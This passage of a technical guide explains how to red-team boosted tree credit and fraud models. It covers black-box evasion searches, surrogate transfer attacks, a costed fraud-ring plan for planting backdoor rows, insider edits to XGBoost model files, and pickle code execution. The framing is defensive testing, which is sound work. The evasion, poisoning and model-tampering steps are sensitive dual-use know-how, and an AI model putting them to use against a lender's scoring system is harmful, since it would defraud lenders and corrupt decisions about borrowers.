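The solver ran out of time on three of the four customers, but only D's result is in doubt. A cheaper attack on B may exist, which would matter if the budget changed. C is safe because any attack would cost at least $2,600.

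Calzavara and colleagues handle unknown rows by counting them first as failures and then as successes, which gives a range. Suppose the team tests 1,000 customers, finds attacks on 15, proves 965 safe and gets no answer for 20. The attack success rate is then between 1.5% and 3.5%. If the agreed limit is 2%, the team can't yet say whether the model passed and should give the solver more time on those 20 customers.

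Before counting an attack as a success, the tester should round the altered row to values the form accepts and send it through the whole test copy. Solvers place a changed value right at a threshold, with a margin of 0.0001 in Kantchelian and colleagues' program, so a bill in whole dollars may round back to the wrong side. The owner can also use the record of which features the attacks changed. If 12 of the 15 attacks rely on the education field, checking applicants' diplomas may protect the lender sooner than retraining the model would.

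## Attacking through the scoring service alone

An outside attacker usually has no model file, so he can't run the exact searches. Instead, he sends rows to the scoring service and reads the replies, and each guess takes a query. His success depends largely on what the service returns.

### Scores and decisions

Some services return a score, such as a predicted default risk of 34%, while others return only "approved" or "refused". The systematic review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) calls attacks on the first kind score-based and attacks on the second decision-based.

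In an invented example, a lender refuses anyone above 30%, and a refused customer starts at 34.0%. She tries one change at a time and keeps those that lower her score:

| Query | Change tried | Score | Decision | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marital status to "single" | 33.1% | Refused | Yes |
| 2 | September bill from 21,000 to 19,400 dollars | 31.6% | Refused | Yes |
| 3 | Education to "university" | 32.4% | Refused | No |
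| 4 | Education to "other" | 29.5% | Approved | Yes |

With scores, she succeeds on the fourth query. If the service returned only decisions, the first three replies would be identical, so she couldn't tell that two of the changes helped and one hurt. She would have failed either way under the three-application limit agreed earlier.

A rounded score is somewhere in between. Near 30%, changing the margin by 0.05 moves the probability by about one percentage point, so rounding to whole percentages can hide smaller improvements.

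### Why small steps find nothing

Several attacks designed for neural networks estimate slopes from the replies. ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, adds a small amount δ to one feature at a time and computes

slope ≈ [loss(x with δ added to feature j) − loss(x)] / δ

The attack then moves each feature in the direction that increases the loss.

On a boosted tree model, this estimate is nearly always zero because the score is constant between thresholds, and a zero estimate gives the attack no direction in which to move the feature. When a step does cross a threshold, the estimate is misleading. If adding 10 dollars to a bill raises the margin by 0.4, the estimate is 0.04 per dollar. At that rate, another thousand dollars would add 40 to the margin, but it may add nothing.

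A tester who runs only ZOO will therefore see the attack fail and may conclude that the model is robust. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured the size of this mistake on four cybersecurity datasets. Their robustness index is the model's average accuracy under attack as the permitted change ε grows from 0 to 0.30:

index = (1 / 0.30) × area under the accuracy curve from ε = 0 to ε = 0.30

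Each feature was rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, so the largest permitted change to any feature is 0.3 standard deviations. If an attack never works, the index equals the ordinary accuracy. If accuracy falls in a straight line from 98% to zero, the index is 0.49.

The results for XGBoost were as follows. Square Attack, which searches at random, and HopSkipJump, which uses only decisions, are explained below.

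| Data | Accuracy without attack | ZOO index | Square Attack index | HopSkipJump index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing web pages | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| Network intrusions (UNSW-NB15) | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| Connected devices (NF-ToN-IoT) | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| Encrypted traffic (HIKARI-2021) | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

On the phishing data, ZOO had almost no effect, while Square Attack cut average accuracy to 36%. A later experiment in the same paper starts from slightly different accuracies for the same model, 97.7% and 37.2%. Over five random seeds, the gap between the two attacks averaged 57.5 percentage points with a standard deviation of 2.9, so it isn't the result of one favorable seed.

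ZOO was not short of queries either. It used 980 for each row at each value of ε (20 steps of 49 queries, because the data have 48 features), while Square Attack used 150. When Rajhans and Khawarey raised the number of ZOO steps from 20 to 200 in a separate test, the index for the phishing model stayed at 0.920. ZOO had some success on UNSW-NB15, where some of its steps crossed thresholds, but it missed most of what Square Attack found.

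None of the attacks checked whether the altered rows were feasible, which limits what the low Square Attack figures show. The paper describes the phishing features as having two or three possible values. A yes-or-no column has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the attack can change it by at most 0.15, which is too little to turn a 1 into a 0. It can turn a 1 into 0.85, which may cross a threshold, but no web page would produce that value. The 0.362 is good evidence that ZOO is a bad test of a boosted tree model, but weak evidence of how easily a phisher could get past this one.

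A red team with the model file can check its black-box attacks before relying on them. It uses an exact search to find rows whose predictions a small change can flip, then runs the black-box attack on those rows. If the attack misses most of them, its failure on other rows is not evidence that the model is robust.

### Random search with scores

Square Attack doesn't estimate slopes. It was designed for images, where it alters random squares of pixels. The order of columns in a table is arbitrary, so there a "square" is just a random group of features. The search works like this:

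1. Pick a random group of features and move each up or down by the full permitted amount.
2. Send the altered row and read the score.
3. Keep the new row if the score moved towards the wrong decision, and otherwise return to the previous one.
4. Repeat until the decision flips or the queries run out.

The customer in the first example did the same thing one feature at a time. This works on boosted trees because a large step is much more likely than a tiny one to cross a threshold. Changing many features together saves queries, but one harmful change in the group can hide several helpful ones, so the groups usually shrink as the search goes on.

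A tester can make the search feasible by having the program draw new values from those the form accepts, rather than move every feature by a fixed amount. The program also recomputes any ratios and skips rows that exceed the attacker's budget. Accepting some changes that leave the score the same also helps, because such ties are common on a boosted tree model, and a search that rejects them all can get stuck in a flat region one step short of a threshold.

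### Bisection with decisions

An attacker who sees only decisions can still find a cut-off quickly if he knows one value of a feature that is approved and another that is refused. Suppose a bill can be any whole number of dollars from 0 to 999,999, and the service approves the customer at 0 but refuses her at 999,999. The attacker tries 500,000. If the service refuses, the cut-off is no higher than that, and he tries 250,000 next. Each query halves the remaining range, so 20 queries are enough to find the exact dollar at which the decision changes, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

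Doing this for 23 such features takes 23 × 20 = 460 queries. The Taiwan data would need 296, because only 13 of its 23 columns are amounts of money. Those 13 take 260 queries, the six repayment statuses take four each, age takes about six, and trying every other code for sex, education and marital status takes six in total. A program with an unrestricted account could send that many queries in seconds, but a loan applicant could never do so.

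Bisection relies on a single cut-off. Suppose a model approves this customer if her bill is below 20,000 dollars, and also if it is between 300,000 and 340,000, because a few unusual customers with bills in that range repaid. Her bill is 400,000. Bisecting between 0 and 400,000 starts at 200,000, where the model refuses her, so the search discards everything above that. It ends at 20,000, a cut of 380,000 dollars, although a cut of just over 60,000 would be enough.

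The result is worse if the model approves her only when the bill is between 300,000 and 340,000 dollars. The service then refuses her at both ends of the range, so bisection has no two differing decisions to search between, and a careless tester records that the bill can't flip the decision. Trying one value every 40,000 dollars first would find this band, using 25 queries for the full range, but it could miss a narrower one. A monotonic constraint on the feature, like those in Hall's model, prevents the problem because the decision can then change only once as the feature rises.

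Even with constraints, searching one feature at a time misses changes that work only when made together, as in the earlier four-leaf example with its added rule.

### HopSkipJump, a search along the boundary

HopSkipJump extends bisection to many features at once. Its aim is to find an approved row as close as possible to the refused one:

1. Find any row with the desired decision, such as a real customer whom the service approved.
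2. Bisect along the straight line between that row and the refused one until reaching the boundary between approval and refusal.
3. At the boundary, send a batch of small random changes and record which of them the service approves.
4. Combine the replies into an estimate of the direction that leads further into approval, take a step that way, and bisect back towards the refused row.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the row stops getting closer or the queries run out.

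In step 4, the estimate from B random changes u₁ to u_B is

direction = (1/B) × (s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + … + s_B u_B)

where s is +1 for an approval and −1 for a refusal. This avoids ZOO's problem because the attack samples at the boundary, where even small changes can produce different replies.

HopSkipJump still needs many samples to estimate the direction well. Suppose the boundary of a 48-feature model is, near the current point, a single threshold on the bill. The other 47 features have no effect there, but their random changes still add noise to the estimate. If the changes follow a normal distribution, an estimate from 20 samples is typically about 60 degrees off the correct direction, while one from 1,000 samples is about 15 degrees off. Rajhans and Khawarey used 20 samples in each of eight rounds, which probably explains much of why HopSkipJump did worse in their table. They also tested it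 on only 120 rows, compared with 300 for the other attacks.

Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, gave HopSkipJump far more queries. They also tested the older boundary attack, which starts from a random row with the desired decision and takes random steps towards the original, without estimating a direction. Both attacks kept fixed features unchanged and used only valid values. The three datasets cover hateful Twitter users, deaths in intensive care and the quality of video transmissions. These are the results for XGBoost:

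| Data | Boundary attack: success | Average queries | HopSkipJump: success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 100% | 275 | 100% | 120,243 |
| Intensive care | 99.9% | 911 | 98.2% | 119,643 |
| Video quality | 81.7% | 58,861 | 67.9% | 103,315 |

These success rates overstate the threat. Both attacks begin with a row that already has the desired decision, so they are guaranteed to succeed if the attacker can alter every feature by any amount. The Twitter data nearly meets that condition, since the attacker could alter 109 of 115 features, and the attacks changed about 103 of them. In the video data the attacker could alter only 9 of 23, which may be why success was lower. For such attacks, a tester should report how many decisions flipped within stated limits on the size of the changes and the number of queries, and ignore the success rate without limits.

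### Transfer through a surrogate model

A transfer attack moves the work away from the service. The attacker trains a surrogate model, attacks it as often as he likes, and sends only the finished row to the target. Itzhakev and colleagues used neural networks as surrogates because a network provides the slopes that a boosted tree model lacks. Their attack has five steps:

1. Collect labelled records with the same features as the target's training data, and train a network on them.
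2. Rank the features by importance, using a separate tree model trained on the same records.
3. Alter the two most important features, along with the feature most closely correlated with each, in the direction that pushes the network towards the wrong answer.
4. Correct the row so that every value is valid. For features that depend on others in a way nobody can write down as a formula, a regression model predicts a consistent value.
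5. If the network still gives the right answer, add the next two features and their correlated partners. Once it gives the wrong answer, send the row to the target.

This attack takes one query per row. On the Twitter data, 36% to 71% of rows fooled both the network and the XGBoost target, depending on which model ranked the features. When the attack picked features at random, 12% did. On the intensive care data, the share was 36% to 49%, compared with 21% for random picks.

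On the video data, every version of the attack succeeded on about 50% of rows. The test rows were evenly divided between the two classes, so an attack that succeeded on every row of one class and none of the other would also score 50%. Success rates by class would have shown whether this happened.

Transfer was much faster than querying for large numbers of rows. Itzhakev and colleagues report that attacking one row took 518 seconds by queries and 244 seconds by transfer, but training took about 240 of those 244 seconds, and the attacker only trains once. At those speeds, attacking a thousand rows would take six days by queries and about an hour by transfer.

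The attacker in this experiment had unusually good data. His dataset had the same features in the same order as the target's, came from the same source and was just as large. The two datasets probably also shared records, because the researchers duplicated rows from the rarer class to balance the data before dividing it between the target and the attacker. The counts for the Twitter data imply about eight copies of each hateful user. If the division was random, about 99% of those users ended up in both training sets. A bank's competitor may have similar customers but wouldn't have the same ones, so its attacks would probably transfer less often than the attacks in this experiment.

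Itzhakev and colleagues also checked whether the altered rows looked unusual compared with genuine rows of the class the model assigned them to. They used two anomaly detectors, each set to flag fewer than 4% of genuine rows. On the Twitter data, both detectors flagged every row from the boundary attack, and one of them flagged every row from most of the transfer attacks. An attack that fools the model on every row can therefore fail completely against a system that also checks its inputs. This protection varies with the data, since the detectors flagged far fewer rows from HopSkipJump and most of the transfer attacks on the intensive care data.

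### Results on credit and fraud models

Published black-box results on lending and payments are fewer and weaker. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest success rate on XGBoost, 95.84%, on a dataset of credit card approvals where the model was 80.3% accurate. Its decision-based attack, designed for structured data, makes larger and larger changes until the decision flips, bisects to find the boundary, then moves one feature at a time back towards its original value as long as the decision stays flipped.

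Two details weaken that result. The attack uses SHAP values, which measure how much each feature contributed to a score, to choose which features to change. Someone who sees only decisions can't compute these values for the target, so the attacker needs either scores or a surrogate. The paper also reports iterations instead of queries. The limit was ten iterations and the average on the credit data was ten, so nearly every run used all ten. According to the paper's analysis, one run can need several queries for each feature, which could be too many for an applicant.

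Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, tested transfer on 284,807 European card transactions from 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. They attacked a surrogate logistic regression with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every feature by the same amount ε in whichever direction increases the loss. With ε at 2.2, 36 fraudulent transactions got past the logistic regression, and 34 of those also got past a random forest, which averages many independent trees instead of adding up corrections as boosting does.

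The paper's 94% transfer rate leaves out the frauds that the surrogate still caught. The logistic regression originally detected about 90 frauds in the test set, so the full attack succeeded on roughly 38% of them. The target was also not a boosted tree model, and the attacker had all of its training data.

The altered rows are hard to interpret as transactions because every column except the time and the amount is a principal component, which mixes the original features to protect customers' privacy. A thief can't shift 28 components by 2.2 each, and nobody outside the bank can say what purchase would have that effect.

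The paper also reports that the share of frauds the logistic regression catches stays at 56% as ε rises above 2.2. This is puzzling because an attack of size ε lowers a logistic regression's margin by ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients, so a large enough ε must get every fraud through. Fok and colleagues suggest that large changes may push the rows somewhere that no longer affects the classification, but the margin formula rules that out. A likelier cause is rounding. When a fraud's predicted probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, the computed slope is zero and the attack leaves the row unchanged. If so, the 56% is false reassurance of the same kind as ZOO's, even though logistic regression isn't a tree model.

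*Security and Robustness of Automated Credit Decision Algorithms* (2026), an executive master's thesis from Aalborg University, has the most realistic choice of features. It compares XGBoost with logistic regression when applicants adjust their income, debt ratio and credit utilisation (the share of available credit in use). The attacks change these features one at a time or together, within budgets from 0.05 to 0.30. XGBoost predicted defaults better, but its decisions flipped significantly more often, which agrees with the digit experiment by Kantchelian and colleagues.

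The thesis hasn't been peer reviewed, and a lender should check two of its assumptions before repeating the test. Many lenders get credit utilisation from a credit bureau instead of asking the applicant. The debt ratio depends on income, so the tester should recompute it when income changes instead of changing it separately.

| Work | Data and target | Access and budget | Feasibility checks | Result |
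|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazoom and colleagues | Credit card approvals, XGBoost | Decisions and SHAP values, ten iterations | Valid ranges and categories | 95.8% success |
| Fok and colleagues | Card fraud, random forest | Surrogate trained on the same data, one query | None | 34 of 36 transferred, about 38% overall |
| Aalborg thesis | Credit applications, XGBoost | Changes of 0.05 to 0.30 | Only three self-reported features | Flipped more often than logistic regression |

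### What the published attacks leave out

These weaknesses are typical of the field. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies that proposed 61 attacks on tabular models, which they collected in early 2025. All 53 measured how often the attack succeeded, but most neglected other questions that matter in practice:

- Only 21 of the 61 attacks have public code.
- Twenty studies used a single dataset or had an unclear threat model.
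- Nineteen tested the attack against a defence, and 15 of those tried only one.
- Fifteen tested whether the attack transfers to other models.
- Eleven considered plausibility, meaning whether the altered row would look realistic to an expert.

Feasibility received more attention, with 44 studies considering it in some form. But only 28 enforced relations between features, and 13 also limited which features can change and what values they can take. Nineteen of the attacks rely on the model's gradients, so they can't be used on a boosted tree model without a surrogate. Three of the reviewers worked on TabularBench, wrote some of the attacks under review, and have long argued for stricter constraints. Their counts are still useful because the reviewers state what a study had to do to qualify under each heading.

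For a red team, missing code may be the most serious of these problems. A team that has to rewrite an attack from its description can easily introduce a mistake, and an attack that fails because of a mistake looks the same as one that fails because the model is robust. Evaluation on a single dataset is less of a problem for a lender that has only one model to test.

Every result in this section is open to at least one criticism. Rajhans and Khawarey used four datasets, published their code and repeated the attacks on a model retrained on attacked rows, but didn't check plausibility. Itzhakev and colleagues addressed plausibility best and used three datasets, but applied the anomaly detectors only after the attacks had finished, so no attack had to evade them. Kazoom and colleagues used five datasets and left defences to future work. Fok and colleagues used one dataset, an undefended model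 and rows that nobody can translate back into purchases. The Aalborg thesis limited its attacker to features that an applicant might misstate, and found that simple retraining reduced flipped decisions but didn't eliminate them.

Studies also rarely measure an attack's success in money. Dyrmishi and colleagues found one exception, an evaluation of the credit-scoring attack CoEvA2 that calculated how much the bank would lose. A lender can calculate this loss on its test copy and report it at several query limits, for example 3 for an applicant, 150 for a fraud ring and 10,000 for someone with an unrestricted account.

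## Tampering with the training data and the model file

Evasion exploits a weakness that the model already has. An attacker who can alter the training data can create a new one, and an attacker who can write to the model file can do so without any training.

### Where bad data gets in

A lender's training table has many contributors, so the red team should trace each column back to the people who can write to it.

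Lenders buy records from credit bureaus and brokers, and security firms buy labelled files from threat feeds, which collect them from users. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) points out that anyone can submit a file to these feeds, and that firms need tens or hundreds of millions of files, too many to check by hand. Antivirus engines supply the labels, so an attacker controls a file's contents but not its label.

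**Customer-supplied fields.** Whatever an applicant types into the form becomes training data if the lender approves the loan.

**Late and disputed labels.** A bank may treat a card payment as genuine until the cardholder disputes it. A fraudulent payment that nobody has noticed before training is then labeled genuine. Customers can also dispute purchases they really made, which causes genuine payments to be labeled as fraud.

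A lending model's decisions affect its later training data, because the lender sees repayment only from the people it approved. A fraud ring can therefore plant rows at a known price. Suppose the ring takes out ten $1,000 loans, each with the same unusual combination of form entries, and repays them all after six months. At 20% a year, each loan costs about $100 in interest, so the ten good rows cost about $1,000. If the next model approves anyone with that combination, the ring can take out large loans and disappear. Its defaults will eventually enter the training data and undo the effect, but if the lender counts a loan as bad only after 90 days of missed payments, the ring has at least three months. Poisoning that makes the model refuse a group can last much longer, because the lender collects no new repayment records from that group.

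An insider can add a line to the training code that changes the labels of chosen rows just before training. The stored data stay clean, so an audit of the database would not find the change.

### Label flips, targeted poisoning and backdoors

Label flipping changes the outcomes in the training data but not the features, usually to make the model worse overall. Targeted poisoning aims to change the model's decision on one or a few rows. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who corrupts the training data so that the model approves her loan.

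A backdoor works on any row that contains a planted pattern, called the trigger. The attacker can plant rows with false labels or correct ones, and a backdoor that uses correct labels is called a clean-label backdoor. The fraud ring's ten loans are an example, since the ring did repay them.

### Ten planted rows

Suppose the ring's ten rows are the only ones with the trigger, and the model starts everybody at a 50% probability of default. All ten have the label "good" (y = 0), so each has g = 0.5 and h = 0.25. If a tree puts them in a leaf of their own, then G = 5 and H = 2.5, and the leaf-value formula gives

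w = −5 / (2.5 + 1) = −1.43 with λ = 1

w = −5 / (2.5 + 10) = −0.40 with λ = 10

With the usual learning rate of 0.3, the first tree lowers the predicted risk of a triggered row to 39% in the first case and only to 47% in the second.

Later trees make up much of the difference because they train on the error left by the smaller leaf value. If every tree isolates the ten rows, their predicted risk falls below a 30% cut-off after three trees with λ = 1 and after nine with λ = 10. A delay of six trees is small in a model with hundreds of them.

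A large λ also reduces the gain from the planted split. The leaf's contribution to that gain, ½G²/(H + λ), falls from 3.6 at λ = 1 to 1.0 at λ = 10. A split between thousands of genuine customers loses almost none of its gain, so training may choose that split instead. Whether it does depends on the rest of the data, and retraining is the only way to find out.

Setting min_child_weight to 5 forbids the leaf, because its H is only 2.5. The ring can respond by planting more rows. It needs 20 in total for the first tree, and 24 to keep the leaf allowed until the predicted risk reaches 30%, where each row adds only 0.21 to H. Planting 24 costs another $1,400. The planted rows can also share a leaf with ordinary customers and pull its value down. The setting also restricts the rest of the lender's model. Among customers with a predicted risk of 2%, a leaf now needs 256 customers instead of 52.

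### Testing on a copy of the pipeline

A backdoor test needs a full copy of the pipeline, including the input checks and the tuning. The steps are:

1. Train several clean models with different random seeds, and record how much their results vary.
2. Choose a trigger that the attacker in the threat model could produce, such as a particular loan purpose together with an odd loan amount.
3. Insert planted rows at the point where that attacker could insert them, at several poison rates. The poison rate is the number of planted rows divided by the size of the training set.
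4. Retrain exactly as the owner would.
5. Take held-back rows that the clean model refuses, add the trigger, and count how many the poisoned model approves.
6. Score the same triggered rows with the clean model.
7. Compare the two models on clean rows, using the AUC, the false alarms and the results for each segment.

Testers are most likely to skip step 6. If the trigger includes a smaller bill or a higher income, a clean model may approve many triggered rows too. In that case the tester has found evasion, and only the difference between the two models comes from the poisoning.

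For label flipping, the tester skips the trigger and measures the loss of accuracy, first with random flips and then with flips chosen to do damage. For targeted poisoning, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, object to averaging success over random targets, because some rows are much easier to poison than others. In a boosted tree model, the easy rows probably include those that fall into small leaves, where one changed label has the largest effect. A red team can report results for those rows separately.

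### What flipped labels do to trees

Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori's *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024) introduced the first label-flipping attack designed for trees. The simple version of the attack tries flipping each row's label in turn, retrains the tree each time, and keeps the flip that reduces accuracy most. It repeats this search for every flip, so choosing 500 flips among 5,000 rows requires training 2.5 million trees. Timber is faster because it retrains only the part of the tree that a flip changes, which is usually one small branch.

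Calzavara and colleagues tested Timber on random forests, letting the attacker flip 10% of the training labels. On Musk2, a dataset of chemical compounds, a faster variant of Timber cut F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, from 0.88 to 0.34. On spam emails, the full version cut it from 0.92 to 0.70. These are worst cases, because the attacker knew the training data and every setting. The researchers left boosted trees for future work. Timber's shortcut would not carry over directly, because flipping a label in a boosted model also changes the errors that all later trees learn from.

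Random flips are a weaker attack, but they have been easier for researchers to try on boosted trees. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) flipped between 10% and 100% of the labels in a set of 8,054 malware files from seven families. XGBoost, LightGBM and a plain gradient boosting machine all started at about 98% accuracy. XGBoost and LightGBM lost accuracy steadily as the flips increased, while the plain version held up about as well as a simple neural network. Tree depth might explain the gap, since deeper trees can isolate mislabelled rows more easily. The paper's introduction also places the flips in the test data, while its methods section places them in the training data. Given these two problems, the results are not a sound basis for a lender to choose a library.

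*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that XGBoost's average accuracy over 24 datasets was 86.2% on clean data, 84.0% under an attack called boundary poisoning and 81.4% under one called hub poisoning. A developer might notice a loss of two to five points but might blame it on a change in the customers.

### Backdoors in boosted trees

The historical reference for backdoors is a 2021 security conference paper on malware by Severi and colleagues. They attacked a 100-tree LightGBM model trained on 600,000 Windows files with 2,351 features each. The attacker adds a trigger to harmless files, submits them to a threat feed, and later puts the same trigger into malware.

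To build the trigger, the attack uses SHAP values to pick the features with the most influence overall. It gives each one a value that is common in the data but doesn't push the score strongly either way, so that there is little evidence against the planted rows.

When 6,000 planted files made up 1% of the training set and the trigger used eight features, the model detected fewer than 3% of the triggered malware files, all of which it had detected before the attack. Just 1,500 planted files pushed accuracy on triggered malware below 50%. Accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1% on average, so an ordinary validation report would have looked normal.

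That attacker could set any feature to any value found in harmless files. This is unrealistic because most of the features are hashes of the file's contents, and it is hard to edit a file to produce a chosen hash. Severi and colleagues therefore wrote a tool that changes 17 features of a real program. In the runs they used to test defences, again with 1% poison, the model still recognised between 56% and 83% of the triggered malware. In a sandbox, the altered harmless files kept their benign label, but only 61% to 66% of the altered malware still worked as malware.

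Weaker attackers also had some success. One had only a fifth of the training data, used a neural network as a surrogate and could change only the 17 editable features. This attacker reduced accuracy on triggered malware by about 11% at a poison rate of 1% and about 40% at 4%. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023) assumes a similar attacker against boosted trees that classify network traffic. That attacker controls no labels and has a small sample of data like the victim's.

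Results from 2025 look worse for the defender, partly because the attacker is also allowed to change labels. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) compute a trigger using a neural network, add it to randomly chosen training rows and relabel those rows with the class the attacker wants. With 1% of the training rows poisoned, XGBoost models across five datasets assigned that class to 93.6% to 100% of triggered rows. Accuracy on clean rows fell by at most about 0.6 percentage points.

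These figures are less informative than they look, for two reasons. In the card-fraud dataset, 99.8% of payments are genuine, so a 99.9% success rate at making the model predict "genuine" is close to what a model with no backdoor would score. The trigger was also optimised to change a clean network's predictions, so some of its success may come from evasion rather than the backdoor. Step 6 of the test would separate the two effects.

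For anyone testing XGBoost, the paper's baseline matters more than its optimised trigger. The baseline, a crude trigger made of random values, succeeded on 99.98% of rows in the census data and 99.73% in the bank marketing data at a poison rate of 2%. The optimised trigger succeeded on 99.51% and 97.27%. A tree can isolate an unusual value with one or two thresholds, so a red team can start with a crude trigger and may never need an optimised one.

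In *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025), a backdoor attack rarely worked on a clean boosted tree model but succeeded on 100% of triggered test rows after an incremental update with the planted rows. A lender that updates its model in place every week therefore gives an attacker a weekly chance to plant such rows.

| Work | Model | Poison rate | Attacker sets labels? | Success on triggered rows |
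|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues, any feature | LightGBM | 1% | No | Over 97% |
| Severi and colleagues, 17 editable features | LightGBM | 1% | No | 17% to 44% |
| Tajalli and colleagues | XGBoost | 1% | Yes | 93.6% to 100% |

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) trains XGBoost on clean rows as a control in its label-flipping and backdoor tests, so a steady XGBoost score in those tests is not evidence of robustness to poisoning.

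### Editing the model file

An insider who can write to the model file can change the model far more precisely than poisoning allows. XGBoost can save a model as JSON, a text format in which every threshold and leaf value is a readable number. Suppose an employee adds a tree with two splits on the September bill, at 19,996.5 and 19,997.5 dollars. The leaf between them has the value −5 and the others have 0. If a customer with a margin of 2, or an 88% risk of default, gets her bill to exactly 19,997 dollars, her margin falls to −3 and her risk to 5%. Scores change only for customers who owe that amount, so the test AUC stays the same unless the test set includes one.

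The red team can make this edit on the test copy and see whether any check stops the altered file before it starts scoring customers.

### Files that run code

Some model file formats let an attacker run code on the computer that loads the file. Python's pickle format stores objects together with instructions for rebuilding them, and an attacker can add other instructions. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2024) demonstrates an attack in which the attacker's code runs when the victim loads a LightGBM model through MLflow, a program that many teams use to store and share models.

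In 2026 the XGBoost project published a list of its own limits. XGBoost's *Security disclosure* confirms three that matter here:

- The library doesn't protect against malicious pickle data.
- When several machines train a model together, the connections between them have no TLS authentication or encryption.
- The library doesn't fully check model files. A false leaf index, or a false length in the binary UBJSON format, can make the program read outside its memory and crash.

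The project considers it impractical to check model files completely. It expects most users to experience a crash at worst, and advises them to try a model in an isolated environment first.

The project's page followed a private report by Srivastava, a security researcher. Srivastava's blog post, *I Found 5 Security Vulnerabilities in XGBoost. Here's What Happened*, makes two stronger claims about version 3.2.0. It says that some false indices silently read neighbouring memory instead of causing a crash, and that an intruder on the training network could run code on every machine. The project's page confirms neither claim in that form. It also states that ordinary training doesn't use the function that sends pickled objects between machines, which limits the second attack to jobs with custom metrics or to interfaces such as PySpark. The severity ratings in the post are Srivastava's own.

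According to Srivastava, the maintainers declined to patch any of the five problems, citing performance and a shortage of developers. XGBoost's *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)* (2026), the release notes for the next version, lists an update to the disclosure under documentation. A vulnerability scanner may therefore not report these problems. Snyk's *xgboost vulnerabilities*, an undated database page, lists no known security issues for the package, and behaviour that the maintainers document as a limit may never get an entry.

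The surrounding software needs the same attention. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) warns of vulnerabilities in MLflow before version 3.15.0. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added one MLflow flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are already using. An intruder on a model server may be able to replace the models stored there. OSV's *MAL-2026-3602* (2026) records malicious code in @ml-toolkit-ts/xgboost, a JavaScript package separate from the official Python library. The code stole credentials and used them to spread to other packages.

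An attacker can also get in through the red team's own tools. ReleaseAlert's *CVE-2026-31229* describes unsafe loading of PyTorch model files in one component of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (up to version 1.20.1), a popular collection of attacks. A team should test untrusted models on a machine that holds no customer records.

### Controls on the data and their evidence

**Provenance** means recording where each row came from, when it arrived and who has changed it since. It makes poisoning reversible but doesn't prevent it. In *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree*, deleting the planted rows from the model brought the attack's success back to the clean level, but the researchers knew which rows to delete. A lender that discovers a bad data supplier can do the same only if it recorded which rows that supplier provided. Proving which data went into a model also doesn't show that the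 data were trustworthy. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) built training sets, including one from credit data, that let manipulated XGBoost models pass an accuracy audit.

**Signing the model file** can protect against the edited leaf. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any edit changes it. XGBoost publishes hashes for some of its release files, as NewReleases' *pypi xgboost 3.4.1* shows, and a lender can compute one for each model it trains. But an employee who can replace the model can probably also replace a hash stored next to it. A digital signature is safer if the employee can't access the signing key and the scoring service refuses unsigned files. Signing doesn't protect against data poisoned before training, because the owner will unknowingly sign the backdoored model.

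**Filters** look for suspicious rows before training. Severi and colleagues tried three filters on their LightGBM model, with 6,000 planted files mixed in among about 300,000 genuine harmless ones. In the table, the strong attack is the one described above, and the blended attack uses only combinations of values that occur together in real harmless files.

| Filter | Strong attack: planted files removed | Genuine files lost | Blended attack: planted files removed | Genuine files lost |
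|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 204 | 8,927 |
| Density clustering | 3,372 | 93,430 | 1,607 | 115,282 |
| Spectral signatures | 961 | 44,999 | 328 | 45,000 |

The isolation forest, which looks for rows that are easy to separate from the rest, caught every file from the strong attack when it examined only the 32 most important features, though it also wrongly removed about 4% of the genuine files. When it examined all 2,351 features, it caught only about 1% of the attack's files. It failed against the blended attack, but that attack was much weaker, since the model still recognised 83% of the triggered malware. An attacker facing this filter therefore has to choose, at least, between a stronger attack and one that is harder to detect. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, later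 improved on the clustering approach by isolating suspicious clusters step by step. They report that their method mitigates two such attacks on boosted trees and neural networks while keeping the models useful.

Calzavara and colleagues tested two defences against flipped labels on their random forests. One gives a row the label of its nearest neighbours when enough of them agree, and the other trains many models on small subsets of the data and takes a vote. Each recovered about 0.15 of F1 on average but still left a loss of about 0.16, even with settings chosen in the defender's favour.

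**Comparing successive models** can reveal a sudden change. The tester trains one model on data up to March and another on data up to April, then scores the same customers with both. Because training can vary randomly, the tester first measures how much two models trained on identical data disagree. According to XGBoost (2026), version 3.3.0 makes training on random samples of rows more reproducible within a session, which should help.

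A backdoor hardly changes accuracy on clean data, so comparing averages would probably miss it. It is better to search for the rows on which the old and new models disagree most. The difference between their margins is a sum of trees, with the old model's leaf values negated, so the exact searches used for evasion can maximise it. The search will also find legitimate changes, so the team should first plant a trigger of its own to learn whether the check finds it.

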